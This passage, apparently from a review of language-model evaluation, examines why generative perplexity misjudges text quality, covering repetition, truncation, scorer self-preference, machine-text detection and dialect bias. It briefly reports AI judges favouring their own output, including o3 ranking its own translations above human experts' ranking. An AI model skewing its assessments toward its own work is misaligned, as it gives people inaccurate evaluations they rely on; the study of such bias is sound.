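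Zhang and colleagues then used the curve to design *selective sampling*, which favours whole texts with a high total probability but rejects any above the turning point. It did worse than all the ordinary decoding methods in the study, though it should have done well if probability determined quality below the turning point. In another test, they paired texts with equal total probability, and raters clearly preferred those written at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples. Two texts can therefore have the same perplexity and differ noticeably in quality, even when their probability is not extreme.

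### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues offer a reason for the turning point, which they call the *expected information hypothesis*. It starts from surprisal as a measure of information: the less predictable a text is, the more it conveys. A text with too much information is hard to process, and one with too little is boring. If people write so as to avoid both, the surprisal of their texts should cluster around its average, which is by definition the entropy of human language. Readers, being used to such texts, should find others unnatural. For some margin ε, a human-like text y should satisfy

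H(p) − ε ≤ −log p(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

where p is the distribution of human text. Nobody knows p, but a good language model approximates it. Its probabilities can stand in for p(y), and its entropy for H(p).

The hypothesis is about whether text seems human, which Meister and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for quality. For example, the phrase "at a later date" could fall inside the interval for a notice and still be useless to a committee member.

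To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on stories written in response to prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy by averaging the surprisal of 100 plain samples. They then generated stories with several decoding methods, including beam search and nucleus sampling, and five people rated each story from 0 to 7 for fluency and naturalness. They ran a parallel test on news summaries. The human stories and the best-rated machine stories had surprisals close to the entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to be far more probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated higher on average than texts outside it, and the difference was statistically significant. The pattern remained when they divided surprisal by length.

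Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were too improbable to fall within the interval, because most decoding methods favour probable tokens. The data are therefore good evidence that overly probable text gets poor ratings, but they barely test the claim about overly surprising text. Training also explains part of the clustering. A model that has learned human text well gives it an average surprisal near the model's own entropy, regardless of what readers prefer, and the highly rated texts included human stories. The machine stories are better evidence, because training doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the ones whose surprisal is near the entropy.

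### Length, repetition and punctuation

Even among good texts, perplexity varies for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), Wang, Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles, which the model had not written. They reasoned that if perplexity measured quality, these passages should all have similar scores.

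Passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. One sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3 and the next had 187.9, but together they had 60.6, lower than either alone. Splitting the passage leaves the words unchanged but removes the first sentence as context for the second.

Repetition had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues added twelve more copies of each passage's last ten tokens, which lowered the mean perplexity from 412 to 4.84. Such a drop is almost inevitable. If a scorer predicts an exact copy of a text with near certainty, adding the copy roughly halves the average surprisal, which reduces the perplexity to about its square root. A passage at 64 would fall to about 8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the added length also lowers perplexity.

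| Tokens copied | Times added | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 412 | – |
| last 1 | 1 | 235 | 70% |
| last 5 | 1 | 50 | 39% |
| last 10 | 1 | 36 | 2% |
| last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

The second row shows that repetition does not always improve the score. Doubling one word lowered the mean perplexity but raised the perplexity of most passages, as it should in a good measure of quality. The mean fell because a few passages had enormous perplexities to begin with; the standard deviation before any copying was 3,546. With GPT-2 Large, a single doubled word usually makes a passage's score worse, while a repeated phrase makes it better. Comparing systems by the plain mean of their perplexities is also unreliable, since a handful of very short texts can decide the result.

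Removing the final punctuation mark raised the mean from 169 to 280, though few readers would think a passage much worse without its last full stop. A system that regularly omits the last full stop could therefore rank below one that writes worse but includes it. The starting value is 169 here rather than 412 because Wang and colleagues filtered the passages by length only in the repetition experiment, which is another sign of how much the mean depends on which passages are included.

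Length and punctuation are fairly easy to control for. Repetition is harder, because it's a real fault and the score gets its direction wrong.

### Words that decoding leaves out

Part of the curve rises because plain samples contain errors. A model spreads a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and over a long text some of them get picked. Top-k and nucleus sampling cut off these low-probability tokens. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all remaining tokens have nonzero probability in the true distribution. But a threshold necessarily discards some possible tokens too.

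Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured that loss. They took 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news, and checked whether truncation would have excluded each token under five open models. Top-k sampling with k at 10 would have excluded 18% of the tokens, and nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 would have excluded 8%. The median human token ranked first or second, but the mean rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the domain, because writers occasionally used tokens that the models ranked very low.

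Those words disproportionately carry meaning. In a separate analysis with three GPT-2 models and k at 10, the cut excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Similarly, most of the surprisal in "at the disused brewery" comes from "disused".

It also limits how literally we can take the expected information hypothesis. *Locally typical sampling*, a related decoding method, applies a similar idea to each token, keeping those whose surprisal is near the average for that position. At its strictest setting in the study, it would have excluded 55% of the tokens that people chose. The average surprisal of a human text may be close to the entropy, but the text mixes very predictable words with surprising ones. *Epsilon sampling*, which keeps every token above a fixed probability, excluded 4.2% of the tokens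 people chose, compared with 8.8% for nucleus sampling in the same comparison, while keeping a similar number of tokens on average.

None of this shows that the excluded words made the texts better. Garcés Arias and colleagues report a near-zero correlation with quality, based on 300 human ratings (Spearman 0.097, p = 0.092). But they compared the ratings with a detector's estimate of how likely it is that a machine wrote the text, not with the text's probability under a language model. The detector uses two features, predictability and variety of wording, and can give a high machine score to both repetitive loops and gibberish. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes a curve that rises and then falls.

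Ratings did not fall as the detector became more confident, which they should have done if resembling human text in predictability and variety made a text good. With 300 ratings, a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. The evidence is less clear when whole methods are compared, because beam search was the easiest to detect and also had the lowest mean rating, 2.00 out of 5, against 3.26 for human text. Matching human statistics seems to rule out some kinds of bad text, but not to show that a text is good.

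### When single texts and averages disagree

Many current models receive further training on human preferences. In the usual method, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted reward without changing too much from its original behaviour. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues studied how a text's reward relates to its probability under the original model in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024).

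Let p be the original model, r the reward and β a constant that controls how far training may move the model. The ideal result of the training is a model q with

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z

Over a large sample from q, the average of log q(y) is close to minus the entropy of q, which is fixed. The average of the left side is therefore nearly fixed too, so a large sample with a higher average log-probability under the original model has a lower average reward.

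Tan and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 family. They generated answers under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, and resampled each batch to make many large sets. The correlation between log-probability and reward was +0.38 across individual answers, but −0.93 across the sets' averages. More probable answers tended to have higher rewards, but the settings that produced more probable answers on average had lower average rewards. This kind of reversal between individuals and groups is called Simpson's paradox.

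The result matters because papers usually compare systems by their average perplexity. A researcher who finds that probability tracks quality across single texts could then use the average to choose a sampling setting, and end up with a bad one. Quality here is the reward model's score, so we don't know how often this happens with human readers. The thousands of sets also come from only 25 settings, so −0.93 reflects far fewer independent comparisons than the number of sets suggests. Tan and colleagues used the total log-probability of each answer instead of the average per token, so differences in length may explain part of the result.

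### A low perplexity can hide an error

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a theorem about a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. It applies to decoder-only Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most chat models, with "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most current methods of encoding token order meet. The model always outputs its most probable token. Suppose it correctly copies every initial part of some infinitely long string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below 1/2. Then for any small ε and every sufficiently large length N, there is another string of length N that the model copies wrongly although

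log-perplexity < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model assigns the first string a probability of 1, γ is 0 and the log-perplexity of the failures approaches 0, the best possible value.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. An earlier theorem about these Transformers shows that changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities. The model therefore still produces the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The flipped bit has a high but limited surprisal, because the proof assumes that computed probabilities never reach zero. Perplexity averages over all N positions, so the effect of this one bit shrinks as N grows. For example, a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Among 10 tokens, it adds 0.69 to the average and doubles the perplexity, but among 1,000 tokens it raises the perplexity by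 only 0.7%.

Veličković and colleagues saw the same effect with a small Transformer and, less clearly, with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ended in a single 1. As the strings got longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply.

The theorem is about judging a model by its perplexity when a correct answer is known, not about readers' ratings. It shows that certain failures exist beyond some length, which depends on the model, and GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once. It doesn't imply that probable texts are usually wrong, or that a more confident model makes more mistakes. The part that applies to text quality is the averaging, since a wrong room number can ruin a long notice and hardly affect its score.

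A second argument in the paper does not depend on length. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Then

log-perplexity = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.01, because each confident error raises perplexity so much. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore select the less accurate one. In an experiment on whether a string contains an odd number of ones, perplexity tracked accuracy closely on strings of the length used in training, with a correlation of −0.94. On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

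### Does the curve hold for a separate scorer?

Holtzman, Zhang, Meister and their colleagues used the writing model's own probabilities, whereas generative perplexity uses another model's. The falling part of the curve probably also appears when another model does the scoring. Wang and colleagues used a separate scorer and found that repeated phrases still lowered perplexity, and almost any language model can easily predict a loop. Predictability rankings are also broadly similar across models. Garcés Arias and colleagues ranked the same human and machine texts by predictability under four models, and the rankings from GPT-2 Medium correlated at 0.88 to 0.90 with those from the three larger ones. Rankings match more easily when the texts differ as widely as loops and gibberish do, and they may match less closely when comparing two competent drafts.

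The turning point of about 7 from the likelihood-trap experiment is not a target for another scorer or another kind of text. The divergence term is zero when a model scores its own plain samples, but it raises the average surprisal when a separate scorer scores human text, and it grows as the scorer gets worse at predicting such text. A researcher who wants a target has to score human texts of the same kind and length with the same scorer.

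The low-probability side of the curve is the part least likely to hold when a weaker model scores a stronger model's writing. In a model's own samples, very improbable text mostly comes from bad draws, and readers are right to dislike it. But a weaker scorer also gives low probabilities to correct and useful words that it failed to predict. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested a news report written after all their models were trained. Keeping only the 10 most probable tokens at each step would have excluded 24.6% of the human writer's tokens under GPT2-XL and 14.8% under the newer Qwen2-7B, although the report's quality was the same in both cases. None of these studies plotted human ratings of a strong model's writing against a weak scorer's probabilities, so they don't show where its best texts would fall on such a curve.

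## The case that a scorer rewards likeness to itself

When one model scores another model's writing, the score depends partly on how alike the two models are. A *reference-free metric*, such as generative perplexity, is computed from the output, and from the input if there is one, without a reference text. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) conclude that researchers should not use these metrics to measure progress on a task, because a system can raise its score by becoming more like the metric's own model and less like a human writer.

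### The argument and where it could fail

Deutsch and colleagues describe a translation system as a function θ(x, y), which gives a number to each possible output y for an input x, combined with a search for the output with the highest number. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also gives a number to each possible output. Anyone could therefore run a search on the metric itself and use it to translate:

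best output for x = the y with the highest M(x, y)

A metric that needs a reference text is different, since a system translating a new sentence has no reference for it.

The argument so far is correct, but it doesn't show bias. A bilingual reader who grades translations without a reference also scores each output, and the translation that reader would score highest may be excellent. To show bias, the argument must also assume that the output the metric scores highest is flawed. That is a safe assumption for generative perplexity, because the most probable texts under GPT-2 Large tend to be repetitive loops.

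The next claim is that developers can find the highest-scoring output, or something close to it. If they can, they can raise the score by searching more cleverly, without building a better system. This could fail in practice, because the number of possible texts is enormous and there is no efficient way to search them for many metrics.

Deutsch and colleagues also claim that a metric favours systems that resemble its own model. The existence of a best output doesn't imply this, since a metric could give many dissimilar texts equally high scores. The claim does hold for perplexity when writers have the same entropy per token, because their scores then differ only because of their divergence from the model.

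Finally, they argue that the metric penalizes any text better than its model's best output, because by definition no text can score higher than that output. But a metric with this fault can still rank existing systems correctly if its model is better than all of them, since closeness to a good model is then a rough sign of quality. The argument is strongest when the writers have surpassed the scorer, as commercial chat models surpassed GPT-2 Large years ago.

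### Tests on three metrics

Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics. *Prism-src* is the average log-probability of a translation, given the source sentence, under a multilingual translation model, so it is closely related to perplexity. *COMET-QE* is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. *QuestEval*, which scores summaries, generates questions and answers from both the document and the summary, then measures how many of the questions a model answers correctly using the other text. They used translations from a 2019 competition, with 10 to 20 systems for each of 18 language pairs, and news summaries from two collections, one with 16 systems and the other with 25.

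They optimized the metrics in three ways:

- For Prism-src, they ran beam search with the metric's own translation model.
- For QuestEval, they built a summary out of the document's sentences, each time adding the sentence that raised the score most.
- For any metric, including COMET-QE, they had an ordinary system produce a list of candidates and kept the one with the best score.

These searches beat every competing system on the metric they optimized. In German-to-English translation, the best COMET-QE score among the competition entries was 0.347, and reranking reached 0.478. But the optimized outputs often scored average or worse on metrics that use a reference text. In one collection, the summaries optimized for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2.

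One of the German sentences is about a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The human translation, "quite a hangover", had an average log-probability of −1.6 under Prism-src, while the beam search output, "only one powerful cat", had −0.4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 5.0 and 1.5. Another sentence contains "mit Mann und Maus", an expression for using everything available. The literal "with man and mouse" scored −0.4, while the free and correct human translation scored −4.8, a perplexity of about 120. The same model produced and scored these mistranslations, so the scores were not an independent check on them.

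Prism-src scored human translations below those of many competing systems. From German to English, it ranked only one system below the human reference. QuestEval scored nearly all the summarization systems above the human summaries. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, and Deutsch and colleagues suggest that its training is the reason. Prism-src uses a model trained to translate on standard translation data, so it probably shares tendencies and mistakes with the systems it grades. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of some human translations. The bias therefore seems to come more from grading with a model trained to generate text, as perplexity always does, than from the lack of a reference text.

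The main weakness of the tests is that no human rated the optimized outputs. Deutsch and colleagues thought a fair comparison would require rating all the other systems again, which was too expensive, so they used reference-based metrics instead. This is partly circular, because those metrics reward resemblance to the reference. The cat and the mouse are clear errors, but two examples don't show how often the searches produced them.

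Inferring bias from low scores for human translations also assumes that the human translations were better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) checked that assumption against expert error annotations from later rounds of the same competition. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first in none of three. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year. The assumption was probably sound for most of the 2019 data, but if the experiment were repeated with current systems, a human translation might deserve a low score.

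Deutsch and colleagues tested for likeness directly by treating each metric's optimized outputs as reference texts and comparing all the systems' outputs with them. A system's similarity to these outputs, measured with BERTScore, had an average correlation of 0.95 with its Prism-src score and 0.92 with its COMET-QE score. For QuestEval, they measured similarity with a question-answering metric instead, and the average correlation was 0.88. The result depends somewhat on the similarity metric. When they used BLEURT, the correlation for Prism-src from French to German was only 0.16.

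The argument predicts high correlations, but they have another possible explanation. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, so similarity to a decent translation may simply reflect quality. An earlier study by Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems similar to itself too high compared with human rankings. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even though that study found no harm from it. This seems fair, but it leaves open how much harm the bias does among systems of similar ability.

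*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested this more directly by using the same models as writers and scorers. Twenty probability-based scorers, built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2, graded summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. Scores tended to be highest when the writer and scorer were the same model, especially when their size and fine-tuning also matched. The effect was stronger when scorers compared the summary with the article than with a human-written summary. Some scorers also favoured longer summaries, which complicates the comparison.

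Shared training data affected scores even between different kinds of model. T5 scorers fine-tuned on the XSUM dataset preferred BART models fine-tuned on XSUM to T5 models without fine-tuning. Resemblance to GPT-2 Large is part of what researchers want from small diffusion models trained on OpenWebText. But training one of those models on better prose could by itself worsen its generative perplexity.

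Deutsch and colleagues still see a use for reference-free metrics. They recommend reporting a summary's perplexity as a rough indicator of fluency but not trying to minimize it, because the scorer's own output would rate as the most fluent possible. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats the advice to treat such metrics as diagnostic tools. In practice, this is close to using perplexity as a minimum standard.

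### A rare fact and a mistake can have the same score

A weak scorer adds a different problem, which comes from the divergence term. Each word contributes the writer's log-probability minus the scorer's. This difference is large when the writer has learned a fact that the scorer hasn't, such as the symbol for tungsten, but also when the writer assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

Suppose a sentence begins "Doctors treat methanol poisoning with". Fomepizole is an antidote to methanol, while flumazenil reverses the effects of certain sedatives. The table gives invented probabilities under two scorers, and each word counts as one token. Both names are rare in the weak scorer's training data.

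| Continuation | Accuracy | Weak scorer's probabilities | Weak scorer's perplexity | Strong scorer's probabilities | Strong scorer's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intravenous fomepizole" | true, specific | 0.1, 0.001 | 100 | 0.1, 0.4 | 5 |
| "intravenous flumazenil" | false, specific | 0.1, 0.001 | 100 | 0.1, 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| "appropriate medication" | true, vague | 0.1, 0.4 | 5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 5 |

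Under the weak scorer, the true and false sentences have the same perplexity, which is much higher than that of the vague one. If the writer gave "fomepizole" a probability of 0.4, its surprisal was 0.92 nats for the writer and 6.91 for the weak scorer, so the word adds 5.99 nats to the divergence. A writer that wrongly gave "flumazenil" a probability of 0.4 would add the same amount, because the divergence measures how much the two models disagree, not which of them is right. Teaching the second writer the correct drug would therefore leave the score unchanged, while teaching it to stop naming drugs would lower perplexity from 100 to 5.

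The strong scorer separates the true sentence from the false one, but it gives the specific truth and the vague phrase the same score, and even that tie depends on the numbers chosen. Doctors can also treat methanol poisoning with ethanol, and a scorer that had learned both treatments would have to split its probability between them. The vague phrase covers both, so it could score higher even if the scorer had learned all the relevant medicine, because the method treats probability as quality.

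The example also suggests a rough way to tell the scorer's ignorance from the writer's error. When a stronger scorer replaces the weak one, the surprisal of "fomepizole" falls and that of "flumazenil" rises. If a word remains improbable under much better models, a mistake is more likely, though the word may just be new or unusual. Any model has trouble predicting a real discovery made after it was trained. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) examined scientific abstracts published after the scorers' training data ended, and linked their perplexity to how surprising and influential the work was.

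### Small models as detectors of machine text

The strongest sign that small scorers favour machine-like prose comes from research on detecting machine-generated text. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested whether one model could recognize text from another. They took human passages from Wikipedia-based questions and creative writing, gave the first 20 tokens of each to a writing model, and collected its continuations. They tried 23 detectors on text from 15 writing models, using 300 human and 300 machine texts in each test.

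Their test does not use perplexity directly. It checks whether a text is more probable than slightly altered copies of it:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′) over altered copies x′

Another model, T5-3B, makes the copies by masking about 15% of the tokens and filling the gaps. A high value of d means most small changes make the text less probable, which is typical of text produced by a language model. The researchers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text has a higher d than a randomly chosen human one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

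OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, detected text from ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, which is from the same family and more than 50 times larger, had an AUC of 0.58. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested versions of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. The final version was consistently the worst detector, and one from the middle of training was the best.

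They explain this by looking at the log-probabilities themselves. OPT-125M consistently gave machine text a higher probability than human text. OPT-6.7B predicted the human text much better, and in most cases gave machine text about the same probability or a lower one. The decomposition from earlier shows what must have changed. If P is the distribution of human text, G the writer's and R the scorer's, the difference in average surprisal between human and machine text is

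[H(P) + KL(P‖R)] − [H(G) + KL(G‖R)]

The two entropies don't depend on the scorer. So if the difference shrinks when a larger scorer replaces a smaller one, the larger scorer must have improved more at predicting human text than at predicting machine text. A small scorer therefore scores machine prose better partly because it predicts human prose poorly.

This means that ranking these passages by their probability under OPT-125M would tend to put machine continuations above the human originals, whichever readers preferred. Nobody rated the human texts, so the result doesn't prove that they were better.

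Two later studies measured perplexity directly. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared human answers to questions with answers of similar length from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, and reported median perplexities. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three commercial models from early 2026 to improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning.

| Study | Scorer | Machine writer | Perplexity of human text | Perplexity of machine text |
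|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidya and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | ChatGPT | 44.3 | 11.4 |
| Baidya and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ChatGPT | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Baidya and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 18.0 |
| Baidya and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Mistral-7B | 25.1 | 10.0 |
| van Nuenen | GPT-2 Small | GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| van Nuenen | GPT-2 Small | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| van Nuenen | GPT-2 Small | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 21.8 |

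Machine text has the lower perplexity in every row. The differences are much smaller in the second study, possibly because a rewrite has to keep the original story, while an answer has no original to follow.

The rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the originals, so repetition doesn't explain their results. The rewrites also used fewer first-person pronouns and fewer words such as "because". Van Nuenen describes the resulting prose as both more elaborate and more generic. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found a similar combination in 200 samples from another collection. The machine texts had a lower GPT-2 perplexity than the human ones (30.2 against 40.0), although a file-compression program shrank them less.

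Lower perplexity is also a poor guide to how much of the author's style a rewrite has lost. GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity the most, yet its rewrites kept the most recognizable traces of the authors' style. Using stylistic features, van Nuenen's program matched 14.3% of them to the right original, compared with 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would match 0.3%.

Some researchers already treat very low perplexity as a fault. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which tries to make machine text read more like human writing, reports that Mistral-7B's output had a GPT-2 perplexity of 9.03, against 23.69 for human text. The paper attributes the low score to over-smooth prose and considers the output of two smaller models, which scored about 27, closer to natural writing.

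More recent evidence weakens the claim that smaller detectors are better. *Variation is the Key* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared each text's log-perplexity with that of several rewrites, using Qwen3 scorers with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger scorers were better at detecting text from recent models. Text from newer models can also be hard to detect with any scorer of this kind. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT, a later method based on the same idea as d(x). At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of news texts by Llama 2 13B but only 2% of those by GPT-5-Chat. A small scorer's preference for machine-like prose may therefore depend heavily on which model wrote it, and results from 2023 are weak evidence about today's best models.

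### Dialect and non-native English

Dialect allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the form of a text and keep its meaning. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared texts in standard American English with versions of them in other varieties. As a yardstick, Yang also damaged the standard texts by inserting random characters or replacing existing ones. These are median ratios across modern open models:

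| Change to the standard text | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.9 times |
| Random characters inserted (5%) | 4.4 times |
| Indian English | 4.0 times |
| African American English | 3.1 times |
| Characters replaced at random (5%) | 3.1 times |
| Appalachian English | 2.1 times |
| Chicano English | 1.5 times |

Rewriting a text in African American English raised its perplexity about as much as replacing one character in twenty with a random one. An embedding model rated each dialect version above 0.98 in similarity to its original, so the meaning probably changed little. As with the two drug names, perplexity did not distinguish unfamiliar text from damaged text.

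A rule-based program produced these dialect texts, and it may have combined features that few speakers would use together. But the effect was similar for real tweets in African American English, whose perplexity was 2.9 times that of standard versions written by people. For reasoning problems, the ratio was 1.65. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also found that perplexity rose substantially when researchers put exam questions into dialect, and that it rose most for Singaporean English.

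Tokenization can push the score the other way for reasons unrelated to language. Alternating capitals lowered perplexity to 0.73 times the original for the standard texts and 0.38 times for the tweets. The capitals probably break words into many short tokens, some of which are easy to predict from the ones before.

Non-native English tends to have lower perplexity than native English. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as machine-written but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that a limited range of expressions made them predictable. A later systematic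 review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false-positive rate across six experiments of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones.

The pattern also appears in professional writing, though less clearly. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) examined 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2023. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035).

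Perplexity harms different groups depending on how people use it. Detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing wrongly flag non-native writers, while quality scores that treat it as good mark down dialect speakers and reward a narrow vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, perplexity fell, which a developer minimizing the score would have counted as progress. Part of the fall may have occurred because a machine did the rewriting.

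### What a stronger scorer would fix

The obvious reply is to replace GPT-2 with a better model. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, arguing that Llama 3 measures the plausibility of modern text more accurately because it has a larger vocabulary and a better grasp of meaning. This fixes the kind of error in the methanol example, because a scorer that has learned the antidote's name no longer treats it as a mistake.

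Using a larger model doesn't seem to remove the penalty for dialect. Yang measured average surprisal on reasoning problems under nine models from three families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Under all nine, the versions in African American English had higher surprisal, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token. The mean gap of 0.56 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.75. The gap did not shrink as model size increased, so although models with more than 12 billion parameters might have a smaller one, the trend gives no reason to expect it.

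The evidence is mixed on whether larger scorers lose their preference for machine-like prose. In the experiments by Mireshghallah and colleagues, the preference for machine text mostly disappeared at 6.7 billion parameters. In those by Baidya and colleagues, moving from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, which is about 12 times larger, reduced the median perplexity of human answers by a factor of 1.7 and that of ChatGPT's answers by a factor of 1.8, so the machine answers' advantage stayed about the same. GPT-2 XL may be too small to show the change.

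A stronger scorer can also favor text that resembles its own. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) had models score human text, text they had written themselves, and human text that a model had edited. Perplexity was generally higher for the human text than for the models' own text, and the edited text fell in between. If the scorer and one of the competing writers are the same model, that writer's divergence is zero, however capable the model is. A rival that writes equally varied and better prose would then get a worse score because it differs from the scorer. Using a scorer from an unrelated model family reduces this advantage, but Liu and colleagues found that shared training data can produce a similar one.

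A strong model may still favor its own writing when asked for a verdict instead of probabilities. In *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark of expert translation, OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while human experts ranked them third.

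## Do diversity scores catch what perplexity misses?

Generative perplexity matters most for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. An enormous number of step sequences can produce the same text, and computing its exact probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. Because repetitive text can get a low generative perplexity, researchers usually report unigram entropy as well. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* plots the two measures against each other and also reports distinct-n, although distinct-1 was 0.10 for four of the five models compared.

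These models are a good test of the scores because most of them are no more capable than GPT-2 Large. If generative perplexity is misleading here, the scorer's limited ability is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Why one repeated text gets the best score

Let x* be the text to which the scorer R gives the highest probability. The average surprisal of a writer's texts is a weighted average, and a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest member. So for every writer G,

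H(G) + KL(G‖R) = average of −log R(x) over texts x from G ≥ −log R(x*)

A writer that always produces x* reaches this minimum. A perfect copy of the scorer scores H(R), which is higher unless the scorer gives the same probability to every text it can produce.

Franca and Tong show that the score also improves at every stage on the way to collapse. If a writer copies the scorer but replaces a share α of its texts with x*, its average surprisal is

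(1 − α) × H(R) + α × (−log R(x*))

which falls steadily as α rises. A developer who keeps lowering the score never reaches a point where losing variety makes it worse.

The same argument applies to any score that grades one text at a time and averages the grades. Suppose a reader gives five texts 9, 7, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 7. A model that always produced the first text would average 9. Replacing GPT-2 Large with a better scorer, an LLM judge or a panel of people doesn't remove this flaw if they still grade each text separately.

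Subtracting the writer's entropy to keep only the divergence, KL(G‖R), is impractical because nobody can estimate the entropy of a distribution over 1,024-token texts from a sample of 1,024 texts. Nearly every text in such a sample is unique, so the simplest estimate is about log 1,024, or 6.93 nats, whether the writer can produce a few thousand texts or billions. Even with a perfect estimate, KL(G‖R) wouldn't penalize the writer for leaving out whole kinds of text.

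### Four samplers with no training

A real model is unlikely to collapse onto a single text, so the proof alone doesn't show that the score is misleading in practice. Franca and Tong therefore built four text generators that use only counts of common tokens and phrases. The generators have no learned parameters and don't use the scorer. The table compares them with real text and two trained diffusion models on OpenWebText. The last column shows MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which compares a whole collection of texts with a collection of human texts and has a maximum of 1.

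| Source | How it produces text | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | people wrote it | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M | trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | cycles through the 400 commonest tokens in order of frequency | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
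| Mirror-5000 | draws half a text from the 5,000 commonest tokens, then copies it | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 commonest | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | draws each token independently from the 64 commonest | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

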